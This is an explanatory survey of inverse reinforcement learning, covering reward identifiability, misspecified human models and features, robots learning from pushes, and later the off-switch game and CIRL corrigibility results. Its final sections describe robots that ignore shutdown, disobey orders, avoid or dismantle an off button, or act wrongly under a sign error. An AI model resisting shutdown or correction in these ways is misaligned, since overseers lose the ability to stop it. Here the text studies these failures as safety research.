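Cao and colleagues proved the general version. Suppose two demonstrators share a reward and follow the entropy model in environments with the same states and actions, but with transition probabilities $T$ and $\tilde T$ or discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ that differ. The pair is value-distinguishing if

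$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

can hold only when at least one of $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. In other words, no genuine shaping of the reward in one environment can pass for a shaping of it in the other. For such a pair, either no reward is consistent with both policies, or exactly one is, up to adding a constant.

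The open and locked doors meet this condition. The open door alone also meets it if the two demonstrators have different discount factors. Cao and colleagues showed that different discount factors always suffice in a standard class of control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. This experiment is hard to run with people, because it requires two people who want exactly the same things and whose patience differs by a known amount.

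A follow-up, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives a condition that is necessary as well as sufficient. With $|S|$ states, the linear equations linking the two unknown value functions must have rank $2|S| - 1$, which leaves only a constant shift undetermined.

These results assume that the policies are known exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that with finite data, the equations must also be well conditioned. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities cause large errors in the estimated reward. A reward that is identifiable in principle can therefore require far more data than is practical to collect.

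### Deadlines

A deadline can replace the second environment. Choices at the last step depend only on immediate reward, so comparing them with earlier choices isolates the effect of future rewards.

Kim and colleagues studied this case under the entropy model and distinguished two levels of identifiability. A problem is weakly identifiable if behaviour determines the total reward of every trajectory from a given start, up to a constant. It is strongly identifiable if behaviour determines the reward of every state and action, up to a constant. They proved that weak identifiability always holds when the starting state is fixed and each action has only one possible result. Strong identifiability also requires trajectories varied enough for the learner to work out the reward of each step from the trajectories' totals.

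Cao and colleagues extended the strong result to random transitions. Their theorem assumes that the reward does not change over time and the learner knows the reward for the final state. It also requires that there is a time at which the person could be in any state, and that different sequences of actions divide the person's time among the states in different enough ways.

In the two-room example, observing the person for two steps, starting in the hall, is enough to determine all four rewards up to a constant. The second step shows how the person weighs staying against pushing in each room, and the first shows how much better it is to make that second choice in the kitchen than in the hall.

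Random transitions can rule out even weak identifiability. Kim and colleagues give the example of an environment that sends the agent to a random state whatever it does. A reward that is 10 higher in one state than elsewhere produces the same random behaviour as a constant reward, because no action makes the agent more likely to reach that state.

### What each kind of data leaves open

These results concern particular demonstrators. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put many kinds of data in one framework. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward into what the learner would see with unlimited data, and a use of the reward as another function $g$, such as computing an optimal policy. The data suffice for that use if

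$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

The learner may then pick any reward that fits, because all of them give the same result.

Skalse and colleagues let rewards depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity that they call $S'$-redistribution. If a push succeeds half the time, adding 10 to the reward for a successful push and subtracting 10 from the reward for a failed one leaves the average reward for pushing the same, so behaviour does not change. The table gives their main results for a single, fixed environment.

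| What the learner observes without limit | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect | Enough for an optimal policy there? |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| A Boltzmann or entropy-maximising policy | Potential shaping, redistribution over next states | Yes |
| Exact total rewards of full trajectories | Shaping with zero potential at every start, rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
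| Boltzmann comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every start, rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Rescaling and rewards of impossible steps, and in some environments much more | Not always |

For most sources, the last column shows that the ambiguity is usually harmless if the agent will act in the environment where the learner gathered its data. This guarantee covers only optimal policies. A change in the reward that leaves the optimal policies the same can still reorder the others, and reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies.

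The two rows on fragments contain a surprise, because noisy comparisons are more informative than noiseless ones. Under the Boltzmann model, the frequency with which people prefer a single step to an empty fragment reveals the exact reward of that step:

$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P},$$

where $P$ is the probability of preferring the step. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that such comparisons normally determine scores only up to an added constant. Here the empty fragment fixes the constant, because its total reward is zero by definition.

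Noiseless comparisons may reveal only the order of the outcomes' rewards. Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the learner infers 0, 1 and 1.5, in the same order. Given a choice between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or worst, an agent should gamble, since the gamble's true expected reward is 1.5. Under the learned reward, the gamble is worth only 0.75 on average, so the agent chooses the middle outcome.

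Noisy comparisons have an advantage only if the noise has the assumed form, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Some reward must also be able to reproduce the comparisons, and for some human preferences no such reward exists.

Combining two sources helps when each rules out changes to the reward that the other does not. For example, exact $Q$-values rule out potential shaping but not redistribution, while exact trajectory totals rule out redistribution but not all shaping. But Skalse and colleagues found that, within a fixed environment, most sources fail to rule out much the same changes, and that data from several environments are a more promising remedy.

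### When the dynamics change

The locked door is a mild case of a general problem. Skalse and colleagues considered two environments with arbitrary transition probabilities. They proved that for any true reward and any function $L(s,a)$, there is a reward that differs from the true one only by redistribution in the first environment, but averages $L(s,a)$ in the second for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two.

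The proof uses two linear equations that the rewards for the possible next states must satisfy for a given state and action. One fixes their average under the old probabilities, and the other sets their average under the new probabilities to $L(s,a)$. Two different probability distributions are linearly independent, so a solution always exists. If the dynamics differ everywhere, the learned reward could rank actions in the new environment in any order, even though it is perfect in the old one. This applies to every data source that redistribution leaves unchanged, including observations of optimal, Boltzmann or entropy-maximising policies.

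The theorem allows rewards of any size, so it makes the problem look worse than it would be in many practical cases. If a door that opened 50% of the time now opens 51% of the time, adding $d$ to the reward for success and subtracting $d$ for failure shifts the average reward for a push by only $0.02d$. Shifting it by 10 would take $d = 500$. A learner that keeps its rewards within a modest range therefore has some protection against small changes in dynamics, but not against large ones, such as the door no longer opening at all.

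Restricting rewards to the state and action rules out redistribution entirely but still allows potential shaping, which was enough to cause the failure at the locked door. Skalse and colleagues note that all forms of shaping remain possible under this restriction when each action has only one possible result, because the state and action then determine the next state.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) still starts from this problem. It proposes planning with a centroid, a kind of average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. This is a reasonable compromise, but the demonstrations give no evidence that the centroid is closer to the true reward than the other rewards that fit.

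### An exact answer that is wrong

All these results assume that the true reward is in the model class and that the person chooses as the behavioural model describes. If either assumption fails, the rewards that fit the data might not include the true reward or anything equivalent to it.

A learner that observes behaviour in only one environment may be unable to detect that its model class is wrong. The zero reward always satisfies Ng and Russell's condition, so at least one reward explains any behaviour. Under the entropy model, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that explains any policy that takes every action with positive probability, whatever produced that policy. A perfect fit is guaranteed in both cases, so it is no evidence that the model class is right.

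Narrower assumptions can be tested. Cao and colleagues derived the conditions under which a reward that depends only on the state can explain a policy in a single environment. For such a reward to explain the policy in the two rooms, the odds of pushing in the hall would have to equal the odds of staying in the kitchen. The person's dislike of the door lowers the odds of pushing and raises the odds of staying, so with $\lambda = 1$ they differ by a factor of about 7. A learner that checked this condition would find that its class was too small.

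Data from two environments provide a similar test, since the theorem allows that no reward may fit both. But a reward that fits both can still be wrong. Suppose the person dislikes a failed push more than walking through, so a failed push has a reward of −3 instead of −1. The true reward then depends on whether the push succeeds, while the learner can represent only rewards that depend on the room and the action. The learner has unlimited data on the person's behaviour, both with the door open and with it locked from the hall side.

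Up to a constant, exactly one reward in the learner's class fits all these choices perfectly. It assigns 0 to staying in the hall, −3 to pushing there, 4 to staying in the kitchen and 5 to pushing there. In each environment, this reward differs from the true reward only by potential shaping. The learner has met every condition of the theorem that it can check.

Now suppose someone locks the door from both sides while the agent is in the kitchen. Pushing and staying both leave the agent there, but the learned reward is 5 for pushing and 4 for staying. The agent therefore pushes at every step and gets a true reward of −1 each time, when staying would have earned 2.

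If the lock had instead changed how much the person liked being in the kitchen, no reward in the class would have fitted both sets of choices. A learner that maximised likelihood would then have settled on a pseudo-true reward, but the imperfect fit would at least have revealed the problem.

A wider class, with rewards that depend on the next state, would have included the true reward. But it would have left the reward for a failed push from the kitchen undetermined until someone watched a person behind a locked kitchen door, because no push from the kitchen failed in either environment. The narrow class does determine a reward for this case, which is the one that matters, but that reward is wrong.

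## First failures found in inverse reinforcement learning and robotics (2015–2021)

Identifiability theorems assume that a person's choices follow a known rule. Researchers who hoped to apply IRL to real people could not rely on this assumption, and from about 2015 they began to work out what goes wrong when it fails.

In an essay for Edge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as a way to align machines with human values. For example, a domestic robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning learns something about how desirable coffee is, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell later made this idea a design principle. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he regards human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about human preferences.

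### Separating wishes from mistakes

Paul Christiano questioned this hope in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Errors therefore cannot come from too little data or a weak algorithm, but Christiano still considered the problem wide open.

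If the aim is to drive as well as an expert, a learner can copy the expert, and a more accurate model gives a better copy. But even a perfectly accurate model copies the expert's mistakes. To do better than the expert, the learner must decide which choices reflect what the expert wants and which are mistakes. Predictive accuracy can't settle this, because an accurate model has to predict both. Only the behavioural model's assumptions about errors can separate them, which is why Christiano called the model of errors "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

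The usual behavioural models treat mistakes as random slips. Christiano argued that people are not rational agents with some noise added, and that describing how they depart from rationality is probably no easier than describing human behaviour completely. Simple error models can work in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He explained why more data and better prediction would not be enough to solve the problem, though he did not prove it unsolvable.

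### Temptation and procrastination

One response is to build known human biases into the behavioural model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) modelled false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ days away is worth $1/(1+kd)$ of its immediate value. With $k = 1$, a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow, but also prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. On day 30, the person changes their mind and takes the 100.

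In one example from Evans and colleagues, a diner goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A learner that assumes consistent preferences infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the cafe, since someone who sets out for the cafe may give in when the doughnuts are close. People reason similarly. In an experiment, 120 people who saw a diner's route and evidence of an earlier preference for the cafe gave the highest ratings to explanations based on temptation.

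However, the richer model also allows more explanations of the same behavior. Suppose the diner takes a long detour to the cafe, past a noodle shop that is closed. The diner may have been avoiding the doughnuts, may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed, or may have chosen the route at random. Allowing for biases and false beliefs therefore removes some misspecification but makes the reward unidentifiable from the behavior.

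In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans simulated what happens when a learner leaves out one of a person's biases. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of −1, waiting gives 0, and finishing gives a reward $R$ that shrinks very slightly with each day's delay. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last day.

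Hyperbolic discounting can explain this even if Alice cares about the task. Suppose $R = 2.5$, $k = 1$, and the reward arrives the day after the work. Ignoring the tiny penalty for lateness, working today is worth $-1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25$ to her, and working tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + 2.5/3 \approx 0.33$. So she puts the task off, and the next day she faces the same comparison. On the last day she can't put it off again, and she works because 0.25 is better than nothing.

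Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners that jointly estimated $R$ and the amount of noise in Alice's choices. Only one allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, the learner that assumed near-optimal choices was very confident that $R$ was below 1, meaning the task was not worth doing for Alice. The learner that allowed discounting never became confident of this. When Alice finally did the task, the near-optimal learner's estimate of $R$ jumped back to about where it had started. Waiting eight days and then working did not fit its model well, so it attributed the whole sequence to noise, which carries almost no information about $R$.

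The near-optimal learner was therefore confidently wrong even though its model fitted well, because a person who doesn't care about a task would also wait for six days. If the data had ended there, they would not have revealed the error.

### Ninety-nine boring days

A wrong reward can also fit the data well when most of a person's actions are steps towards a distant goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly on 99% of the days.

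A learner with the correct reward would predict the person's behavior correctly every day if its model of how work leads to the goal were also exact. But if that model wrongly treats 97 days of work as enough, the learner predicts rest on days 98 and 99 and is right on only 98% of the days. This small error in a different part of the model makes the correct reward predict behavior less accurately than the wrong one.

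Likelihood penalizes the wrong reward more than a count of correct predictions does, but not always enough to favor the correct one. Suppose the "enjoys boredom" learner gives boring work a probability of 99% every day, which leaves 1% for what happens on day 100. It then gives the whole record a probability of $0.99^{99} \times 0.01 \approx 0.004$. If a learner with the correct reward gives each day's actual activity a probability of $q$, it gives the record a probability of $q^{100}$, which is lower than the first learner's when $q$ is below about 94.6%. With 999 boring days before the goal, and the probability of boring work raised to 99.9%, the correct reward has the lower likelihood when $q$ is below about 99.2%. The longer the plan, the more precisely a learner has to model it for the correct reward to have the higher likelihood.

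The wrong reward leads to wrong predictions when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, a learner that has inferred that the person enjoys boredom predicts that the person will ignore it.

One objection is that real behaviour contains more clues than this example. A student who wants to pass an exam studies differently from one who enjoys studying, so a learner that had inferred the goal could predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans accept this as reasonable, but point to a case where a similar expectation failed. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built around such trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a plain sequence. The tree structure mattered mainly in uncommon sentences, which had little effect on the average score. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that a learner might give extra weight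 to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as the one for day 100, although someone would first have to identify them.

More varied data would not always help. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because they are in denial about the risks or expect to relapse. The theory that this person values smoking makes accurate predictions in a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would not find the person's true values even with unlimited data of this kind, which agrees with Christiano's argument.

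### How a robot can tell that it has misread a push

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a robot arm carries a cup and a person pushes the arm because it is too close to their body. The robot's features include the arm's distance from the table but not its distance from the person. The push also happens to lower the arm, so the robot infers that the person wants the cup nearer the table.

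The standard method always learns something from a push. The robot has a planned trajectory $\xi_R$ and a list of weights $\hat\theta$ that give the cost of each feature. It works out the trajectory $\xi_H$ that the push would produce, compares the feature totals $\Phi$ of the two, and shifts the weights to make the new trajectory cheaper:

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big),$$

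where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the push reduces the distance from the table, the cost of being far from the table goes up.

Bobu and colleagues added a check on whether any candidate explains the push. They assumed that people don't waste effort, so someone who wants the arm lower will push it more or less straight down. The robot therefore searches for the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed its known features in the same way, and compares it with the actual push $u_H$. Under a Boltzmann model of pushes, the best estimate of the person's reliability is approximately

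$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\big(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. Suppose the actual push has a squared size of 10. If the smallest equivalent push has a squared size of 9, the person wasted little effort and $\hat\beta$ is 3.5. If it has a squared size of 1, as might happen when the person pushed mostly sideways, $\hat\beta$ is about 0.4. A low value suggests that the person was trying to change something that the robot does not represent.

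The robot then uses Bayes' rule to convert $\hat\beta$ into the probability that the push concerns a feature it knows. Bobu and colleagues had already measured how $\hat\beta$ was distributed when the robot had the relevant feature and when it didn't, using recorded pushes of each kind. The robot multiplies its usual change in the weights by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with this probability, so it learns as before from a push that it can explain and almost nothing from one that it can't.

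A full Bayesian treatment would consider every combination of weights and reliability, but this takes too long while a person is holding the arm. A robot can analyse complete demonstrations afterwards, and for these *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) does the full calculation on a grid of 19 weightings and nine values of the reliability $\beta$. The probability concentrates on a single weighting with a high $\beta$ when that weighting explains the demonstration well. If no weighting does, the probability spreads over all of them at the lowest values of $\beta$.

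### Results with people

Bobu and colleagues first asked 12 people to push a robot arm once each time it carried a cup. Each push was meant to change the arm's height above the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. They then calculated $\hat\beta$ with different features removed from the robot's list. The values were significantly higher when the list included the feature the person meant to correct ($p = 0.0017$), and close to zero when it did not. Pushes meant to correct missing features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody intended.

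In another study, 12 people pushed a robot arm to correct it while it was learning. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Each person tried both learning methods without knowing how the methods worked.

The robot with the check came significantly closer to the desired movement, as measured by its features, when the feature was missing ($p = 0.001$), and the two methods did equally well when it was present ($p = 0.9991$). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the check ($p = 0.0046$), but their ratings of whether the robot completed the task as they wanted and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly.

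The participants' ratings fit what the method can do, which is to stop the robot from drawing a false conclusion. The check does not supply the missing feature, so an arm that ignores a push away from someone's body is still too close to that person. The study was also small, and the researchers told participants which movement to aim for, so it did not test the method on people's own preferences.

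The demonstrations in the 2020 paper showed that confidence can also be low when the robot has the right feature. When 12 people tried to keep the arm away from a laptop, which was one of the robot's features, ten of the demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weighting. The robot also had a feature for keeping the cup close to the table, but those demonstrations gave less clear results. The cost for this feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the ideal movement was to drop to the table at once and slide along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy. The robot clearly identified the right weighting only when it combined all 12.

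### How much a missing feature can cost

A learner with missing features may match a person's behavior perfectly on the features it observes and still do the opposite of what the person wants. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with five cells in a row, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best policy goes right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells, for an average reward of 0.75 per step. The learner can observe only whether it is in the middle cell, and it tries to match how often the demonstrator is there. Going left and moving between the first two cells matches equally well but earns an average of −0.75 per step.

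A worse demonstration would be safer. If the demonstrator instead moves back and forth between the third and fourth cells, the learner might copy this exactly and earn 0.25 per step. The only other deterministic policy that matches the demonstration moves between the second and third cells and earns −0.25 per step.

Haug and colleagues measure this danger with a quantity called the teaching risk. The true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $w^*$, scaled to have length 1, and a matrix $A$ turns the true features into those that the learner observes. The teaching risk is

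$$\rho = \max_{Av = 0,\ \|v\| \leq 1} \langle w^*, v \rangle,$$

the largest change in reward that a change of length 1 in the features can cause without the learner noticing. It is 1 in the five-cell example, because the middle cell has a weight of zero and all of the reward depends on the other cells. The courier's weights of 1 on speed and −3 on noise become 0.32 and −0.95 after scaling. A learner that observes only speed therefore has a teaching risk of 0.95, while one that observes only noise has a risk of 0.32.

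If the learner matches the demonstrator's feature totals to within $\varepsilon$, as far as it can observe them, Haug and colleagues proved that the true rewards of the two policies differ by less than

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma} + \rho D.$$

Here $D$ is the largest possible distance between the feature totals of two policies, and $\sigma$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales any change that the learner can fully observe. Better imitation reduces the first term, but only better features can reduce the second. In simulated grids with 100 features, learners with a low teaching risk performed consistently well. Learners with a high risk varied more, but many still did well, so the bound is often too pessimistic.

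Haug and colleagues also proved that when the teaching risk is above zero and the feature totals of all possible policies form a region with a smooth boundary, a truly optimal policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent. Missing features would then be easy to detect, because even a perfect demonstrator would seem to make mistakes. But with finitely many states and actions, the region has corners, and at a corner one policy can be optimal under many different rewards. The courier's daytime choices are an example, since a reward for speed alone explains them perfectly.

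The proposed remedy is to teach the learner features as well as behaviour, for instance by installing a new sensor. In the simulations, adding whichever available feature most reduced the teaching risk worked much better than adding features at random. The method requires someone who knows the true reward and which features the learner lacks, so a learner cannot use it to check itself.

### Wrong assumptions about the options

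Even when the features are right and the person is reliable, a learner may be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

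To find out which errors of this kind matter most, Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in four grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best path from one set of options, and a robot inferred the person's reward while assuming a different set. The true reward was always among the robot's candidates. The table shows how much true reward the robot lost on average compared with a robot that knew the real options. "Best option" means the best in either set, and each row covers 24 trials.

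| Could the person choose the best option? | Options that the robot assumed | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some real options missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Some false options added | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some added | −0.001 |
| No | Some false options added | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing and some added | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. When the person could choose the best option, the errors were harmless on average. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be mistaken for the other. Every harmful mistake is then offset by the reverse mistake, which helps by the same amount.

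The last row includes a loss of 24.7 in one trial. In one example, the person has only bad paths available and chooses the one with slightly less lava. The robot leaves out the worse path that the person rejected and wrongly assumes that better paths were available. Of the paths the robot considers, the chosen one is the longest and has the most lava, so the robot infers that the person likes both long paths and lava.

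Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, which makes the disastrous combination less likely, but assuming extra options can still cause failures. The peanut robot goes wrong because it assumes an option that the shopper did not notice. The shopper noticed only one packet, so their choice is the worst one on the robot's list. In another simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, which led to a loss of 0.67.

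### Wrong candidates that fit well

Estimating confidence can reveal a problem only when every candidate reward fits the demonstrations badly. After a single demonstration, the robot described earlier was highly confident that the goal was to avoid a laptop, when it was actually to avoid a person.

The estimate can be misleading, as the courier example shows. A learner that considers only speed can infer either that the courier likes it or that the courier dislikes it, with the size of the fitted weight $w$ as its confidence. From daytime choices alone, it infers that the courier likes speed, with a confidence of 1. From night choices alone, it infers that the courier dislikes speed, with a confidence of 2. Both conclusions are wrong, even though each fits its data perfectly. Only a mixture of day and night choices lowers the confidence, and by the weights calculated earlier, a small share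 of night choices lowers it only slightly.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification* acknowledges that low confidence does not show whether the reward class lacks the true reward or the model of how people choose is wrong. If a designer adds features when the real problem is the behavioural model, the method may find a reward in the larger class that explains the person's mistakes as preferences.

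A larger class also makes later errors harder to detect, because it is more likely to contain a wrong reward that fits the data. The paper calls this a fundamental problem for expressive classes. The only remedy it offers is a data set large and varied enough that no single wrong reward can explain all of it.

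## Why uncertainty about the reward did not guarantee deference (2016–2018)

Even if a learner cannot detect that its reward is wrong, a person watching it may notice and press the off switch. This helps only if the agent leaves the switch working. An agent that is certain of its objective has a reason to disable the switch, because the agent can achieve nothing once it is off.

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell proposed to remove a machine's reason to resist shutdown by making it initially uncertain about human values. The machine's only purpose is to realise those values, and it learns about them from people's choices. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also known as an assistance game, formalises this idea. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. If the person reaches for the off switch, the robot has evidence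 that its plan is bad for the person, and so a reason to accept shutdown.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied the smallest case. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, but it does not know $U$. It can act at once, which yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

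A rational person allows the action when $U$ is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch, so waiting yields whichever of $U$ and 0 is larger. That is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, so the same holds on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$. For example, if the robot thinks $U$ is 2 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2, acting at once is worth 0.6 on average and waiting 1.6.

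The robot can tolerate some human error. If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 1.34. The advantage of waiting disappears at an error rate of about 38%, and above that the robot does better by ignoring the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

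They also worked out the trade-off for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what those overrulings would cost if they were random. The first is what the robot gains because they are not random, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how steeply the person's approval rises with $U$. A robot that is sure of $U$ has $s^2 = 0$, so it gains nothing from waiting and loses something whenever the person might err.

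### When every candidate approves of the action

The theorem for a rational person assumes that the robot wants what the person wants, the person knows $U$ and acts on it, the game ends after one decision, and the switch is the robot's only source of information. It also assumes that the robot's belief about $U$ matches the distribution from which $U$ is drawn. This last assumption includes realizability, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of misspecification for later work.

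Suppose every reward in the robot's class makes the action worth either 1 or 2, with equal probability, when its true value is −5. If the robot assumes the person is rational, it expects them to approve the action under either reward. Acting and waiting are then both worth 1.5, so any penalty for waiting makes the robot act. If it instead assumes a Boltzmann person who makes mistakes and allows an action of value $U$ with probability $\sigma(U)$, it values waiting at only about 1.25. It therefore acts at once and the person receives −5, although they would have pressed the off switch more than 99% of the time.

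Pressing the switch beforehand would not help. A press is a mistake under either candidate reward, but the person is more likely to make that mistake if the action is worth 1 than if it is worth 2. One press therefore lowers the robot's estimate from 1.5 to about 1.31, and a second lowers it to about 1.16. No number of presses can lower it below 1, because it is a weighted average of 1 and 2. The robot is uncertain about the reward and learns from the person's behaviour, as Russell proposed, but neither reward it considers possible would justify shutdown.

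### Robots that follow orders and robots that interpret them

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examined how a robot's behaviour changes as it learns from a person's orders. In each round of the simulations, the person orders one of 10 actions. An action's reward is a weighted sum of 10 features, and the person's orders are Boltzmann-rational. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action with the highest estimated reward, even if the person ordered a different one.

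With a correct model, this robot eventually does better than one that always obeys, because it learns to disobey the person's mistaken orders. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the right features, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A robot that was missing features obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed.

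The courier example shows how a missing feature causes disobedience. Suppose three night routes have speeds of 1, 2 and 3, only the middle one is quiet, and the person orders the robot to take it. A robot that considers only speed can never rank that route above both others, because a positive weight on speed favours the fastest route and a negative weight favours the slowest. It therefore always treats the order as a mistake. A robot that also considers noise can explain the order and follow it.

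A wrong estimate of the person's reliability did less harm. Milli and colleagues proved that if the robot uses maximum likelihood, an error in the assumed noise level only rescales the estimated reward weights, so the robot takes the same actions. The result does not hold for a fully Bayesian robot, because the assumed noise level affects how far the orders move its estimate from its prior.

Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. After a single order, a maximum-likelihood robot should obey as long as some setting of the weights makes that order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if that order had been its only evidence. If it would have disobeyed too often, it concludes that its features are wrong and goes on obeying. In the simulations, a test period of ten orders improved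 the results when features were missing and did not worsen them afterwards when no features were missing.

The test catches only orders that no candidate can explain. If the courier's customer always chooses between two routes of different speeds, some weight on speed explains each order on its own. The speed-only robot therefore gets a perfect score even if the orders contradict one another, as the day and night choices do.

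### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objected that a shutdown button exists for cases in which something else in the system has gone wrong, so it should not depend on the reward model being right.

In Carey's main example, a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, and a safe one is worth 1. The unknown $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot believe the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$, or either 2 or 54. The faulty robot has the right prior over $\theta$ and updates on the person's orders, but it prefers the risky action for both values of $\theta$, so nothing it learns about $\theta$ would change its choice.

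The faulty robot encounters the bad value of $\theta$ in 5% of cases, which lowers its expected value by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so the robot's expected value is negative whatever orders the person gives. A shutdown command does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to follow it, because shutdown is worth 0 and the robot expects at least 2 otherwise.

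Carey then tried several repairs:

| Change to the robot | Result |
|---|---|
| It always shuts down when ordered | The person can secure an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action, then shutdown if the robot disobeys |
| The same, but it can avoid the place where the button works | The faulty robot avoids it, and the expected loss returns |
| It also gets a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when its reward model is right, so it is useless |
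| Shutdown pays what it would have expected from continuing | It accepts shutdown if avoiding the button costs a little, but not if avoiding it brings a small gain |

The last fix is a simple form of utility indifference, which aims to make an agent neither seek nor avoid shutdown. Carey notes that a robot could quite plausibly gain a little by dismantling the shutdown button, since it might find another use for the parts.

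The test from Milli and colleagues can also fail. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's software represents both as the same action. The robot predicts every choice and passes the test. It then performs the bad action whenever it tries to copy the person. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every shutdown order after the test period.

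Carey's examples show that the earlier theorems fail when the robot's beliefs about the reward are wrong, and that the resulting losses can be large. Carey chose the probabilities and rewards to make this point, so they aren't evidence of how often such errors occur.

### Fully updated deference

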